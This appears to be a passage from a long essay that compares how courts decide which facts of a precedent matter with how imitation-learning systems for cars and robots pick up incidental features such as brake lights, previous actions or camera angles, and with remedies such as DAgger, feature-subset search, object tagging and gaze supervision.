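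Leggatt believes lawyers use both approaches, mostly without noticing. In *Grant*, Wright used both within a few pages when he quoted Atkin's formula in full and then asked which features of the snail case had been essential.

### Whether the earlier case constrained anyone

If later courts choose what a case stands for, it is hard to see how the case ever constrained them. Simpson raised this objection in 1961, arguing that on such a theory nobody could say a later court had misunderstood the ratio of an earlier case. A case that lawyers read in two ways would have two ratios, the ratio of today's decision would be a prediction of how later courts will read it, and a case standing alone would have no ratio.

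*Mullen*, the mouse case, shows how odd this would be. Lord Hunter and his colleagues disagreed about what it had decided, and most lawyers would assume that somebody was misreading it. The emergency orders of 2025 show the problem more clearly. If *Boyle* settled what *Wilcox* bound, the lower courts that had distinguished *Wilcox* before then could not have disobeyed it.

Samek defended the theory by separating the rule a judge lays down from whatever binds later courts. A later court can misunderstand the judge's rule, and any statement of how courts will read that rule is a prophecy, though the rule itself is not. This distinction preserves the ordinary way of talking but concedes Simpson's main point, which Samek did willingly. He thought the binding ratio was a fiction, and he noted that even Cross had allowed that the ratio might vary with later interpretation.

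Samek also argued, too broadly, that a rule with uncertain limits cannot command obedience, because nobody knows exactly what it commands. "Drive slowly near the school" sets no exact speed, but a driver who passes the school at ninety miles an hour has disobeyed it.

A better reply to Simpson is that later courts do have a choice, but the earlier case limits it. Even a court that distinguishes the case must leave its result standing, and that result excludes every rule under which Donoghue would lose, including the one Stevenson argued for. The limit is modest, since all sixty million candidates in our count are consistent with the result.

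The court's reasoning excludes far more candidates. The Encyclopedia observes that a court's reasoning, read as a whole, tends to support one level of generality over the others. Atkin's examples of soap and ointment rule out limiting the rule to drinks. His emphasis on inspection explains why the opaque glass mattered, and suggests describing it as something that left no reasonable chance of examining the contents. If the reasoning settles how to treat seven of the ten facts and leaves two options for each of the other three, the sixty million candidates fall to eight.

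People go to court about those eight. Grant's trial lasted twenty days, and nobody would pay for that to find out whether *Donoghue* covers another snail in a bottle. The law reports therefore collect disputes that precedent did not settle, and a reader who knows precedents only from the reports will think them less constraining than a manufacturer taking legal advice would.

Later judges also have more choice in some cases than in others. The Privy Council in *Grant* could have confined *Donoghue* to drinks without disturbing its result, but only by ignoring what Atkin had said about soap. In *Dorset Yacht*, neither the result of *Donoghue* nor the reasoning behind the narrower ruling settled whether people are liable for damage that others do deliberately. Diplock agreed with the lower court that this was "at bottom a matter of public policy" and that the judges would have to resolve it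 themselves.

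## Whether examples alone show which features matter

Stone argued that a single case is consistent with too many rules. The judges who extended *Donoghue* to underwear and yachts had only a few cases, but a machine can learn from thousands of demonstrations. If every varied example excludes some candidate rules, as *Grant* did for *Donoghue*, a large enough collection might exclude all but the right one, and nobody would have to explain what the expert was responding to.

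The brake light example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that in the recording of 1,000 frames, a pedestrian is in the road in exactly those frames where the driver brakes.

| Pedestrian | Brake light | Driver | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | On | Brakes | 98 |
| Present | Off | Brakes | 2 |
| Absent | On | Drives on | 2 |
| Absent | Off | Drives on | 898 |

A learner that fitted the recording perfectly would choose "brake for pedestrians," which is right on all 1,000 frames, over "brake when the light is on," which is wrong on four. But a pedestrian is much harder to recognize in an image than a light. If the learner misjudges whether a pedestrian is present in 1 percent of frames, the right rule makes ten errors and the shortcut makes four. A recording a hundred times as long would have 400 frames that distinguish the rules instead of four, but the error rates would still be 1 percent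 and 0.4 percent. The extra footage helps only if it makes the learner better at recognizing pedestrians.

### Traces of past actions

Brake lights are one of many features that reflect a driver's last action. Pressing the brake also slows the car and makes the scenery pass more slowly. De Haan and colleagues represent this with a variable $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$, the previous observation and the previous action, which influences every feature of the current observation $X^t$. Drivers mostly repeat their last action, so any feature that reflects it also predicts the next one. When the learner is driving, though, these features reflect its own actions instead of the expert's.

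To measure the damage, de Haan and colleagues gave learners the previous action directly. They used MountainCar (a simulated car that has to climb a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the games, they printed a symbol on the screen showing the expert's previous action, and compared the resulting policy with one trained on the unmarked screen. In MountainCar and Hopper, they added the previous action to the inputs, and replaced it with random noise for comparison. The networks and the demonstrations were otherwise the same.

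The usual way to check a trained model is to test it on examples held back from training, and all the policies reached almost zero error on held-back demonstrations. In use, the policies without the extra information approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action predicted the held-back demonstrations better than the one that didn't, but played worse, so the usual test ranked the two policies in the wrong order.

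A statistical test on the recordings did no better. In MountainCar, the added incidental feature shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's action, while the two real causes shared 0.377 and 0.707, so the incidental feature looked more important than one of the causes. A standard method of causal discovery measures how much information each feature adds about the action once $Z^t$ is known. The causes added 0.013 and 0.019 bits and the incidental feature added 0.027, all close to zero, which would imply that none of them caused the action. The method fails because the car's previous state and action determine its current state, which therefore adds no new information.

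De Haan and colleagues also reprint figures from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy received an overhead view of the scene, and the other also received the car's recent path. The figures include perplexity, which here measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-back recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
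| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with history predicted the expert better than the one without, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. These figures are weaker evidence than the controlled trials because the margins of error on the collisions overlap and Wang and colleagues did not set out to test for causal confusion. But they show the same pattern in a setting where nobody had planted a misleading feature.

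### Cars that stay stopped

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found a version of this problem in policies that drove in a simulated town. The policies used one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". In the recordings, a car waiting at a red light in one frame is nearly always still waiting in the next, so low speed predicts no acceleration. A policy that learns this correlation may never set off again after stopping at a light, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem.

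Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and counted an inertia failure whenever the car sat still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data, and on most tasks the policies trained on only 10 hours did best. The researchers suggest that most driving consists of a few simple behaviors, so extra hours add mostly repetition and very little that is new. They also noticed another shortcut, which was that the policies reacted better to cars whose model and color were common in the recordings.

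As a partial remedy, the researchers had the network estimate the car's speed from the image, so that it would use visual signs of movement instead of relying on the speedometer. In an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather, this raised the success rate from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets, but only from 54 to 56 percent in regular traffic, and some cars still failed to start. The comparison between amounts of data is rough because it rests on four training runs per amount, and changing only the random seed could shift a policy's success rate by up to 42 percent.

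Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the general pattern the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. When a light turns green, a policy that always repeats the expert's last action makes only one mistake, at the moment the driver switches from brake to throttle, which adds almost nothing to the training error. They expected the problem wherever an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the learner can infer the past ones from what it sees. Two consecutive video frames are often enough to infer them.

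They also devised a test for it. They trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, with no information about the surroundings, and ran it on both the expert and the clone. The clone was more predictable than the expert for all six simulated robots they tried. For the Hopper robot, the average squared error was 0.0086 on the expert's actions and 0.0011 on the clone's. More predictable clones tended to perform worse, and some clones of a running robot never took a first step.

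Their remedy penalizes the network for keeping any information about the previous action that the next action does not share. With this penalty alone, the Hopper policy was about ten times worse at predicting the expert's next action on held-back data, yet its average reward rose from 293 to 683. An engineer choosing between the two policies by prediction accuracy would have picked the one with the lower reward.

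The penalty works because Wen and colleagues already knew which feature was incidental. Removing the history would have been a mistake, since in five of the six tasks ordinary policies that saw two frames beat those that saw only one. A single frame did not show how fast the robot was moving, so a past action could be necessary information even though it could also mislead the policy.

### A correction that relearns the whole action

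Those experiments used small networks trained from scratch. Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Retraining such a model for each workplace is expensive, so engineers would like to leave it unchanged and attach a small module that learns corrections from a human operator. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026), published in November, explains why an obvious way of doing this goes wrong.

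When the operator takes over, the base model still computes the action it would have taken, $a_b$, while the robot carries out the operator's action, $a_h$. The module should learn the difference:

$$\Delta^* = a_h - a_b.$$

It seems natural to show the module $a_b$, since that is the thing it has to correct. Suppose it does see $a_b$ and outputs a correction $\Delta$, so that the robot's final action is $f = a_b + \Delta$. The module's error is then

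$$\Delta - \Delta^* = a_b + \Delta - a_h = f - a_h,$$

which is also the error of a policy $f$ that tries to copy the operator outright. Every possible correction corresponds to one complete policy with the same error, and the reverse. Training the correction is therefore the same problem as cloning the operator from scratch. This is their theorem, and it assumes that the module can represent any function of its inputs.

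If the base model's action would move a plug 5 millimetres to the left and the operator instead moves it 2 millimetres to the right, the correction is 7 millimetres to the right. The module receives the base model's action as input, so it can produce 5 of those millimetres by reversing that action's sign. It must work out the other 2, which are the operator's whole movement, from the camera images. A small module with a handful of examples is bad at this, and it has to do it exactly when a far larger model has just failed.

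Guo and colleagues' solution is to withhold $a_b$ and give the module only the length of the base model's planned step. They tested it on a robot arm that had to push three kinds of plug into a power strip. With two hours of human corrections, the average success rate rose from 10.0 to 53.3 percent. When the base model was instead retrained with the same two hours added to its training data, it reached only 20.0 percent. With ten trials per plug, the exact figures are uncertain, but the gain is large.

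The more direct test of the theorem was a simulation in which a robot placed a soft pad on a target. The base model succeeded 57.5 percent of the time and the corrected one 95.0 percent. When Guo and colleagues fed the base model's action back into the module, success dropped to 40.0 percent, worse than with no correction. The gripper often hovered over the target, making tiny movements back and forth until time ran out.

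They argue that no amount of data removes this shortcut, because the exact solution itself cancels the base action. That is right, but the theorem doesn't show that the exact solution is a bad policy. With enough corrections, a clone of the operator would be a good one. The theorem alone also doesn't explain why the remedy works. If the base model always responds in the same way to the same images and instruction, then on a fixed task a sufficiently powerful module could reconstruct $a_b$ from the images and cancel it as before. Withholding the input probably helps because a small module can't do that, so a modest correction becomes easier to learn than the operator's full behavior.

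### Robots that follow the camera angle

Shortcuts can also come from sources other than past actions. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings pooled from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three models consistently went to pick up a can of Coke instead. The two tasks came from different laboratories' recordings, and the models had evidently relied more on something about the scene than on the instruction.

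In one experiment, researchers trained a robot-control model, $\pi_0$, on a real arm with two cameras. All recordings of the first task came from the first camera, and all recordings of the second task came from the second. The researchers then gave the model the instruction for the second task while showing it the view from the first camera. The robot often carried out the first task instead, and it did the right one in only 20 percent of trials. Both the instruction and the camera angle had predicted the action perfectly in training, and the model had mostly learned to rely on the angle.

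Ordinary tests can fail to reveal that a model ignores its instructions. *LangForce* (2026) describes a model trained with its instructions blanked out that still succeeded on 44.6 percent of attempts across 24 kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8 percent for the same kind of model trained with them. If each scene has its own task, the model can tell what to do from the picture alone. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that several models kept a high success rate on a common benchmark after the researchers removed the language instructions. When given a new instruction in a familiar scene, the models often reached for the object they had handled there in training.

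*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) also describes the opposite shortcut, in which a familiar instruction can trigger a familiar movement even though the camera shows that the situation has changed. A model needs the instruction to identify which object to pick up and the image to locate it, so neither input is incidental in itself, but the model can rely too heavily on either.

The benchmark *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) measures such failures by changing one thing at a time. One model succeeded 93.6 percent of the time when the background changed but only 10.4 percent when the camera moved. Scores for changed instructions are harder to interpret, since rewording an instruction doesn't affect a model that ignores it.

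Performance on this benchmark has improved quickly. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 percent overall, though its method does not by itself solve the problem of changed viewpoints. A model in *RoboSeed* (2026) reached 80.03 percent without any training on the altered scenes, compared with 96.75 percent on the originals. In tests by Guo and colleagues, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra put a mug in a microwave 94.8 percent of the time before anyone corrected it. The researchers had chosen this task because changes in camera angle and starting position made it especially hard for $\pi_{0.5}$, the successor to $\pi_0$. Models with much broader training can evidently avoid some shortcuts that more narrowly trained models take.

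### Spencer's objection

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) doubt that these failures have much to do with causes. They blame covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the learner's inputs, and think that feedback makes it severe. A small mistake changes what the learner sees next, which makes another mistake more likely. If a policy errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of decisions in training, its errors over $T$ steps can grow as fast as $T^2\varepsilon$ instead of $T\varepsilon$. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, that is up to 10 expected errors instead of 0.1.

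They argue formally that de Haan and colleagues' examples contain no true confounder, because the learner can observe everything that influenced the expert. The brake light predicts braking on its own, but it adds nothing for a learner that takes the road fully into account. Without a confounder, $p(A^t \mid do(X^t))$ and $p(A^t \mid X^t)$ are the same, provided $X^t$ means the whole observation. With unlimited recordings that cover every combination of features, ordinary cloning would find the right policy. When it doesn't, either the data are insufficient or the model cannot represent the expert's policy.

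Our table of 1,000 frames supports this. It contains the four frames that distinguish the pedestrian from the light, and the learner went wrong because it was bad at detecting pedestrians.

Spencer and colleagues also ran ordinary cloning on seven standard control tasks, with 25 demonstrations each, and found that it nearly always came within the expert's margin of error. They report that cloning also gave reasonable results on de Haan and colleagues' tasks with better optimization and different models. Adding the previous action made no real difference on MountainCar, where the score went from -107.8 to -105.4 (the expert scored -99.6). On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the score fell from 5,349 to 4,451. This drop resembles the harm de Haan and colleagues described, but it could be chance because the scores varied so much between runs.

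They concede that cloning fails even with unlimited data if the expert responded to something the learner cannot see. In Codevilla and colleagues' simulator, the expert was a program with access to the exact position of every car and pedestrian, while the learner had a single camera image. Wen and colleagues deliberately hid the robots' speeds from the learner but not from the expert. The objection is therefore strongest against the experiments in which de Haan and colleagues added a feature to a complete observation, and much weaker against the driving results.

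Recent work on robot arms mostly favors Spencer's side. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 diffusion policies, which generate movements by refining random noise in steps. They varied how much history each policy saw and how many demonstrations it was trained on. Long histories hurt performance on some tasks when data were scarce, but adding demonstrations reduced the harm, and a better network design removed much of it. They suspect that the policies overfit a small dataset and then drift into unfamiliar situations, but note that nobody has yet tested rigorously whether causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

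In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied a version of the copycat test to both older and newer methods. The actions of policies that predict a single best action still depended on previous actions more than the expert's did, while those of diffusion policies depended on them far less. Torne and colleagues improved the diffusion policies by training them to reconstruct their past actions, which is almost the reverse of what Wen and colleagues had done. Learning from histories therefore does not always cause the copycat problem, and a remedy for one kind of learner may harm another.

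One experiment could distinguish the two accounts. The experimenter would show the learner everything the expert used, give it a model powerful enough to represent the expert's policy, and keep adding recordings that cover every combination of features. If Spencer and colleagues are right, the gap between policies with and without the previous action should shrink to zero. If it levels off above zero, their account is incomplete. Agarwal and colleagues come closest to this experiment, but they varied the whole history rather than the previous action alone.

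Removing the feedback would also help. An experimenter could let the expert keep driving, change only the incidental feature, and record the policy's first decision, before any mistake of its own can affect what it sees. Xing and colleagues' camera test is similar, because the arm's actions can't change which camera the experimenter has chosen, and the policy still performed the wrong task. A shortcut can therefore do harm without feedback, although feedback can make it much more damaging. Covariate shift in the broader sense does cover the camera test, but then the two sides are describing the same failure in different terms.

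The proposed remedies differ. De Haan and colleagues want to use interventions to find which features cause the expert's actions. Spencer and colleagues would instead give more weight to recorded situations that resemble those the learner encounters, which requires a simulator but no further questions to the expert. If that worked on hard problems, nobody would need to know which features were causes. Spencer and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, their method limits the accumulation of errors, but they could not show much benefit in practice because plain cloning already did so well on the standard tasks.

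### When more examples help

Xing and colleagues give a formula that shows why the amount of data can matter so little. Let $u$ be the features that should determine the action, such as the instruction, and let $v$ be an incidental feature, such as the camera angle. They measure the link between the two on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (each fully determines the other). For two equally large sets of recordings that have no tasks or angles in common, and in which $u$ and $v$ vary independently within each set, the link is

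$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ is the total variety within the two sets, measured in bits.

If each set has one task filmed from one angle, $C$ is 0 and the link is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, the variety in each set is 2 bits for the tasks and 2 for the angles, so $C$ is 8 and the link falls to a third. The formula does not include the number of recordings, so filming the same two arrangements a thousand more times would not change the link. Similarly, a hundred more cases about snails in ginger beer would not have settled the law on underwear.

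Varying the angles within each set weakens the link between angle and task but never removes it, because the angle still shows which set a recording came from. The link disappears if the sets overlap so that both have the same mix of angles, since the angle then carries no information about the task.

The experiments with the real arm are consistent with this. When Xing and colleagues added recordings of a third object, filmed from both angles, success on the mismatched combinations rose from 20 to 75 percent. When they instead used software to generate each scene as it would look from the other camera, success reached 55 percent. In a simulation, they increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle. This made the training data more varied but also made the angle an even better clue to the task, and success on unfamiliar combinations fell to zero.

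More recordings of the same kind help if the real reason and the shortcut disagree in some of the learner's existing examples, but the learner has too few of those examples or is still too poor at recognizing the reason. That seems to be the situation in most of Agarwal and colleagues' tasks. Such recordings can't help if the two never disagree, or if the expert was responding to something the recordings leave out. More varied recordings help if the incidental features vary independently of the right action, which is hard to arrange for a feature nobody has thought of. *CofactVLA* (2026) notes that methods that try to correct for such shortcuts during training cannot supply a concept the underlying model never learned.

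Even with the third object added, every recording still fits the rule "follow the camera angle for the first two objects and the instruction for the third." The rule is absurd, and the robot's success suggests that it had mostly learned something simpler, but the preference for simpler rules came from the model and its earlier training, not from the recordings. To exclude the absurd rule with evidence, someone would have to film the first object from the second angle, and they would think to do that only if they already suspected that the angle was the problem.

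## Whether changing cases or marking features finds what matters

The absurd camera rule survived because nobody had filmed the first object from the second angle. Engineers who can run new trials can change a situation and see whether the right action changes, instead of relying on existing recordings. A lawyer applying Wambaugh's test imagines the same kind of change. Engineers can also have the expert point out the relevant features, much as the judge in Goodhart's theory selects the material facts.

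### Setting the brake light by hand

In the recording of 1,000 frames, the brake-light rule made four errors. The pedestrian rule made ten, because the learner was bad at spotting pedestrians. Suppose an engineer stages 1,000 more scenes on a test track, puts a dummy pedestrian in the road in half of them, and tosses a coin each time to decide whether the brake light is on. The driver brakes for the dummy and ignores the light. On these scenes, the brake-light rule is wrong about 500 times and the pedestrian rule still about ten. The learner is no better at spotting pedestrians, but the brake-light rule no longer fits the data.

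Wambaugh's test does the same thing as a thought experiment, so someone has to guess the answer, whereas on the test track the driver supplies it. It is also unclear how to reverse the neighbour principle, but the engineer has no such difficulty because a light is either on or off.

Changing one thing at a time has the same weakness as Wambaugh's test, though. Suppose a pedestrian is crossing in front of a red traffic signal. If the engineer removes the pedestrian, the driver still stops for the signal, and if the engineer turns the signal green, the driver still stops for the pedestrian. Neither seems necessary, just as neither ruling did in the imagined version of *Mullen*. The engineer can fix this by also testing a green signal with an empty road. Two features need only four scenes, but thirty would need more than a billion, so the engineer needs some way to choose which scenes to try.

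### One policy for every set of features

De Haan and colleagues begin by training a single policy that can work with any subset of the features. Let $X$ be the list of $n$ features, and let $G$ be a list of $n$ ones and zeros, with a one for each feature the policy may use. The policy is

$$\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\ G]),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so a zero in $G$ blanks out that feature. The network $f$ also receives $G$ itself, which lets it tell a hidden feature from one that happens to equal zero. At each training step the computer picks a new $G$ at random, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from whatever is left. Afterwards the researchers can set $G$ to any of the $2^n$ subsets and get a working policy without further training.

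The researchers can't tell from the recordings which subset is right, so they score the subsets in one of two ways. If the expert is available, they run a mixture of the policies, pick out the situations in which the policies disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there. A subset scores well if its policy chooses the same actions as the expert. Otherwise, they run a policy on the whole task and score its subset by the total reward, such as the points in a game.

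Nobody can score a billion subsets one by one. De Haan and colleagues therefore assume that each feature raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount, whatever other features are in use:

$$\text{score}(G) \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i G_i.$$

With thirty features, the program has 31 numbers to estimate. It tries a subset of the features, fits the weights to all the scores so far, and then favours subsets with a high predicted score.

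Suppose the car's policy scores 2 with neither feature, 9 with the pedestrian alone, 1 with the brake light alone and 5 with both. The average score is 7 with the pedestrian and 1.5 without, so the pedestrian's weight is 5.5. The averages for the brake light are 3 and 5.5, so its weight is −2.5. The program keeps the pedestrian and drops the light. The assumption can fail when features interact. If two features each helped a lot alone but interfered with each other, both might have positive weights, and the program would wrongly keep both.

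On MountainCar and Hopper, with the previous action added to the inputs, the reward version found the correct subset within tens of episodes. GAIL, a rival method that adjusts a policy until its runs resemble the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. The added input didn't noticeably mislead GAIL, so GAIL's drawback was the number of episodes it needed.

The video games were harder because a screen consists of thousands of pixels, and no single pixel represents the ball. De Haan and colleagues first trained a network to compress each frame into 30 numbers (50 for UpNDown), encouraging it to keep different aspects of the scene in different numbers. Compression reduced performance somewhat. But the search, guided by reward, brought Pong and UpNDown up to the level of a policy that saw compressed frames without the misleading symbol, and it also improved Enduro. To check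 what the search had discarded in Pong, the researchers replaced the discarded numbers with random values and redrew the picture. The ball and paddles stayed in place, and only the printed symbol changed.

Asking the expert did not work on the games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. A Pong policy could agree with the expert on almost every frame and still miss the ball. Agreement measures how well a set of features explains what the expert did, while reward measures how well a policy can play using them. A lawyer who used reward as the standard would read a precedent in whatever way led to the best results, even if the court had something else in mind.

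### Features that come mixed together

The search needs a list of features that are each either relevant or incidental. De Haan and colleagues tested what happens when each feature mixes the two. They took the three numbers that describe MountainCar, one of which is the previous action, and rotated them so that each new number blended all three. The blends contain the same information, but no subset of them leaves out the previous action and keeps the rest. With the blended numbers, the policy scored −145 instead of −137 after 30 episodes of the reward version, and −165 instead of −140 after 20 expert queries.

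Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, argue that the features don't need to be separate. They applied the reward search to a simulated two-armed robot that picks up a red cube with one hand and passes it to the other. During training, six other cubes always lay in the same places on the table, and the researchers removed them for the test. An ordinary policy's success rate fell from 89 to 23 percent. The success rate of the policy with the search fell only from 96 to 82 percent, although nobody had tried to disentangle its features, which were 153,600 numbers from a standard image network.

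Chen and colleagues also give a proof, but for a different kind of entanglement, in which features can influence one another, as a pedestrian's position influences the shadow on the road. In the rotated MountainCar, the expert's action depends on all three blends, so the only correct subset is the full set, which reintroduces the previous action. The robot's success suggests that its image features were separate enough for the search to be useful.

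A subset chosen at random reached 48 percent, so 25 of the 59 points gained came from training with randomly hidden features rather than from the search. An ordinary policy trained on varied demonstrations reached 91 percent when the number of extra cubes ranged evenly from one to six, with changing colours and positions, but some of those scenes closely resembled the cleared table. It reached only 34 percent when there were always six extra cubes.

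### Correcting the learner where it goes wrong

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", an older method that doesn't look for features. The learner first trains on recordings of the expert and then takes control. The expert gives the right action for each situation the learner gets into. The researchers add these answers to the data, retrain the learner on everything collected so far, and repeat.

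A car that has learned the brake-light shortcut will drive towards a pedestrian when its brake light is off, and the expert will say "brake". Each such frame is an error for the light rule. That rule started with about six fewer errors than the pedestrian rule, so seven new frames are enough to make the pedestrian rule fit better. The learner's own mistakes produce these informative examples, so the method works even if nobody suspects that the light is the problem.

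Ross and colleagues prove a limit on the damage that remains. Imagine that the learner controls the first $t$ steps of a run and the expert takes over for the rest. Letting the learner control one more step can add to the total cost only if it chooses differently from the expert at that step. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong choice can add when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's error rate in the situations that it gets itself into. Adding up the steps one at a time gives

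$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the total cost of a run of $T$ steps and $\pi^*$ is the expert. With 100 steps, an error rate of one in a thousand and $u = 5$, the extra cost is at most 0.5, whereas plain cloning can add as much as 10. The advantage depends on mistakes that an expert can put right. If one wrong turn takes the car off a bridge, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

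DAgger requires a lot of work from the expert. In de Haan and colleagues' comparison, it needed hundreds of expert answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to overcome the added feature, while their method improved the policy after only a few. Their expert was a program, which doesn't get tired, but Spencer and colleagues point out that a human has to give quick commands to a machine that isn't obeying them, which is hard to do well.

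In a common variant, the person takes over when the robot goes wrong. Guo and colleagues retrained a robot this way for comparison in their plug test. They also tried a method that used two hours of demonstrations and then let the robot explore for a reward, but it succeeded only 3.3 percent of the time. Few people would want to find the right features for a car this way on a real road, because the search might try a policy that cannot see pedestrians.

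Spencer and colleagues also say that someone has to ask the expert when the learner can't fully reproduce the expert's policy and gets into situations the expert never encountered, because the recordings don't show how to recover. For example, recordings of good drivers on dry roads don't show how to get out of a skid. If the expert did encounter every such situation occasionally, a good simulator and the old recordings are enough in theory.

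### Choosing where each run begins

Experimenters can rarely change a single feature partway through a task, but they can usually choose how the task starts. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this control to find incidental features without asking the expert questions or measuring reward.

In the car example, each demonstration would start at a random speed and position, with or without a pedestrian ahead. At the first instant the driver has not yet touched a pedal, so the brake light can't reflect anything the driver saw. The method checks whether each feature is statistically linked, at that instant, to some part of the true situation that is also linked to the driver's next few actions. The pedestrian's image passes because both the image and the driver's braking depend on where the pedestrian is. The brake light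 isn't linked to any part of the situation, so the method hides it for the whole run.

Pfrommer and colleagues tried this on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a target with a jointed arm. In each, a marker in the corner of the picture showed the expert's previous action. The resulting policies far outperformed ordinary cloning and came close to policies trained with the marker covered by hand. They fell further short of those policies on the arm task, probably because the network that compressed the images had not fully separated the marker from the rest.

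They prove that, with unlimited demonstrations and under certain assumptions, the method never hides a feature the expert relies on, though it may leave an incidental one visible. One assumption is that incidental features don't mislead the expert. A lower court makes a similar assumption when it treats a binding precedent as correct. The method also needs a record of the true situation at the start of each run, which is easy to get from a simulator but much harder on a real street.

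### Markers and spoken hints

All these methods infer the relevant features from behaviour, but it may be quicker to ask people which features matter. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), people mark the important objects while they teach a robot.

Their example is a robot that learns to pick up a coffee cup from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands beside it. Suppose the cup is at position $c$ along the counter and the bowl is always 20 centimetres to its left, at $b = c - 20$. Then for any number $a$, the rule

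$$\text{reach for } a\,c + (1-a)(b+20)$$

produces exactly the same movement in every demonstration. With $a = 1$ the robot reaches for the cup, with $a = 0$ it reaches for a point beside the bowl, and no quantity of such demonstrations favours one over the other. If someone moves the bowl, only $a = 1$ still works.

Before demonstrating, the teacher sticks small printed tags on the objects that matter, then says things like "pick up the cup" while moving the robot. Software finds the tagged and named objects in the camera images and blacks out everything else. In the first phase of training, the robot learns to imitate the teacher from the blacked-out images, and part of its network has to reproduce the positions of the tags. In the second, another network learns to extract the same information from the complete images. The finished robot needs no tags or hints, and the researchers paint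 the tags out of the training images so that it can't learn to depend on them.

In one simulated task, the robot practised picking up a red block from the left and right of a table, and was then also tested with the block in the middle. After 120 demonstrations, the robot almost always picked it up from the middle when trained with CIVIL, but did so less than 20 percent of the time when trained with the alternatives.

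Dai and colleagues also gave ten people five minutes to teach a real robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, once with tags and speech and once without. People gave about nine demonstrations on average with the extra work, and about eleven without it. The researchers then trained each method on seven minutes' worth of the pooled demonstrations. The robot trained with CIVIL succeeded more than 77 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent for ordinary cloning, even though it had fewer demonstrations to learn from. The test used only nine arrangements, each tried with three trained robots, and eight of the ten teachers had worked with robots before, so novices might do worse.

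Marking the right objects was not enough by itself. In four kitchen tasks, a rival method that also had the relevant objects marked succeeded less than 15 percent of the time. It still received the whole image alongside those objects, and it had to find them again during the task, which often failed when the gripper touched them.

Marking an object also leaves open which of its properties matters. In another simulated task, the robot had to open a drawer if a bulb was lit and slide a door if it was not. Naming the bulb directed the robot's attention to it, but the robot still had to learn from the demonstrations that the correct action depended on whether the bulb was lit. Montrose made the same complaint about material facts. Marking reduces the number of candidates, but varied examples are still needed to identify what matters.

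Dai and colleagues acknowledge that teachers may forget an object or mention an irrelevant one. Forgetting an object is the worse mistake, because the software blacks it out and the robot trains without seeing it.

### Following the demonstrator's eyes

People may look at the features they rely on even when they can't name them. For *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked during 1,160 minutes of play on 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving.

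For each frame, they drew a blurred spot where the player was looking and added fainter spots for nearby moments. In the Atari games a glance one frame earlier or later had 70 percent of the weight, and a glance two frames away had 49 percent. They included later glances because people often look at a place just before it becomes important. Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BC} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{GP}.$$

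The first term is the usual error in predicting the player's action. The second is the difference between the gaze map and a map of where in the image the network responds most strongly, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that difference. The finished policy plays without gaze data.

On the ordinary games, the average score was 13.0 percent higher than for plain cloning. When the researchers added a symbol showing the previous action, as de Haan and colleagues had done, the advantage rose to 27.1 percent. The abstract's figure of 179 percent compares this improvement with those from other methods. In simulated driving, the gain was about 8 percent on both familiar and unfamiliar routes.

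Gaze did not undo the harm from the symbol. In 11 of the 15 games, the policy trained with gaze on the marked screens still scored lower than a plain clone trained on unmarked ones. On Q*bert it scored 5,840, compared with 8,646 for the plain clone trained without the symbol and 3,597 for the one trained with it. Covering the symbol would have worked better, but only for someone who knew it was the problem. The researchers added the symbol to the training images, so the players probably never saw it, whereas a real distraction might draw their gaze.

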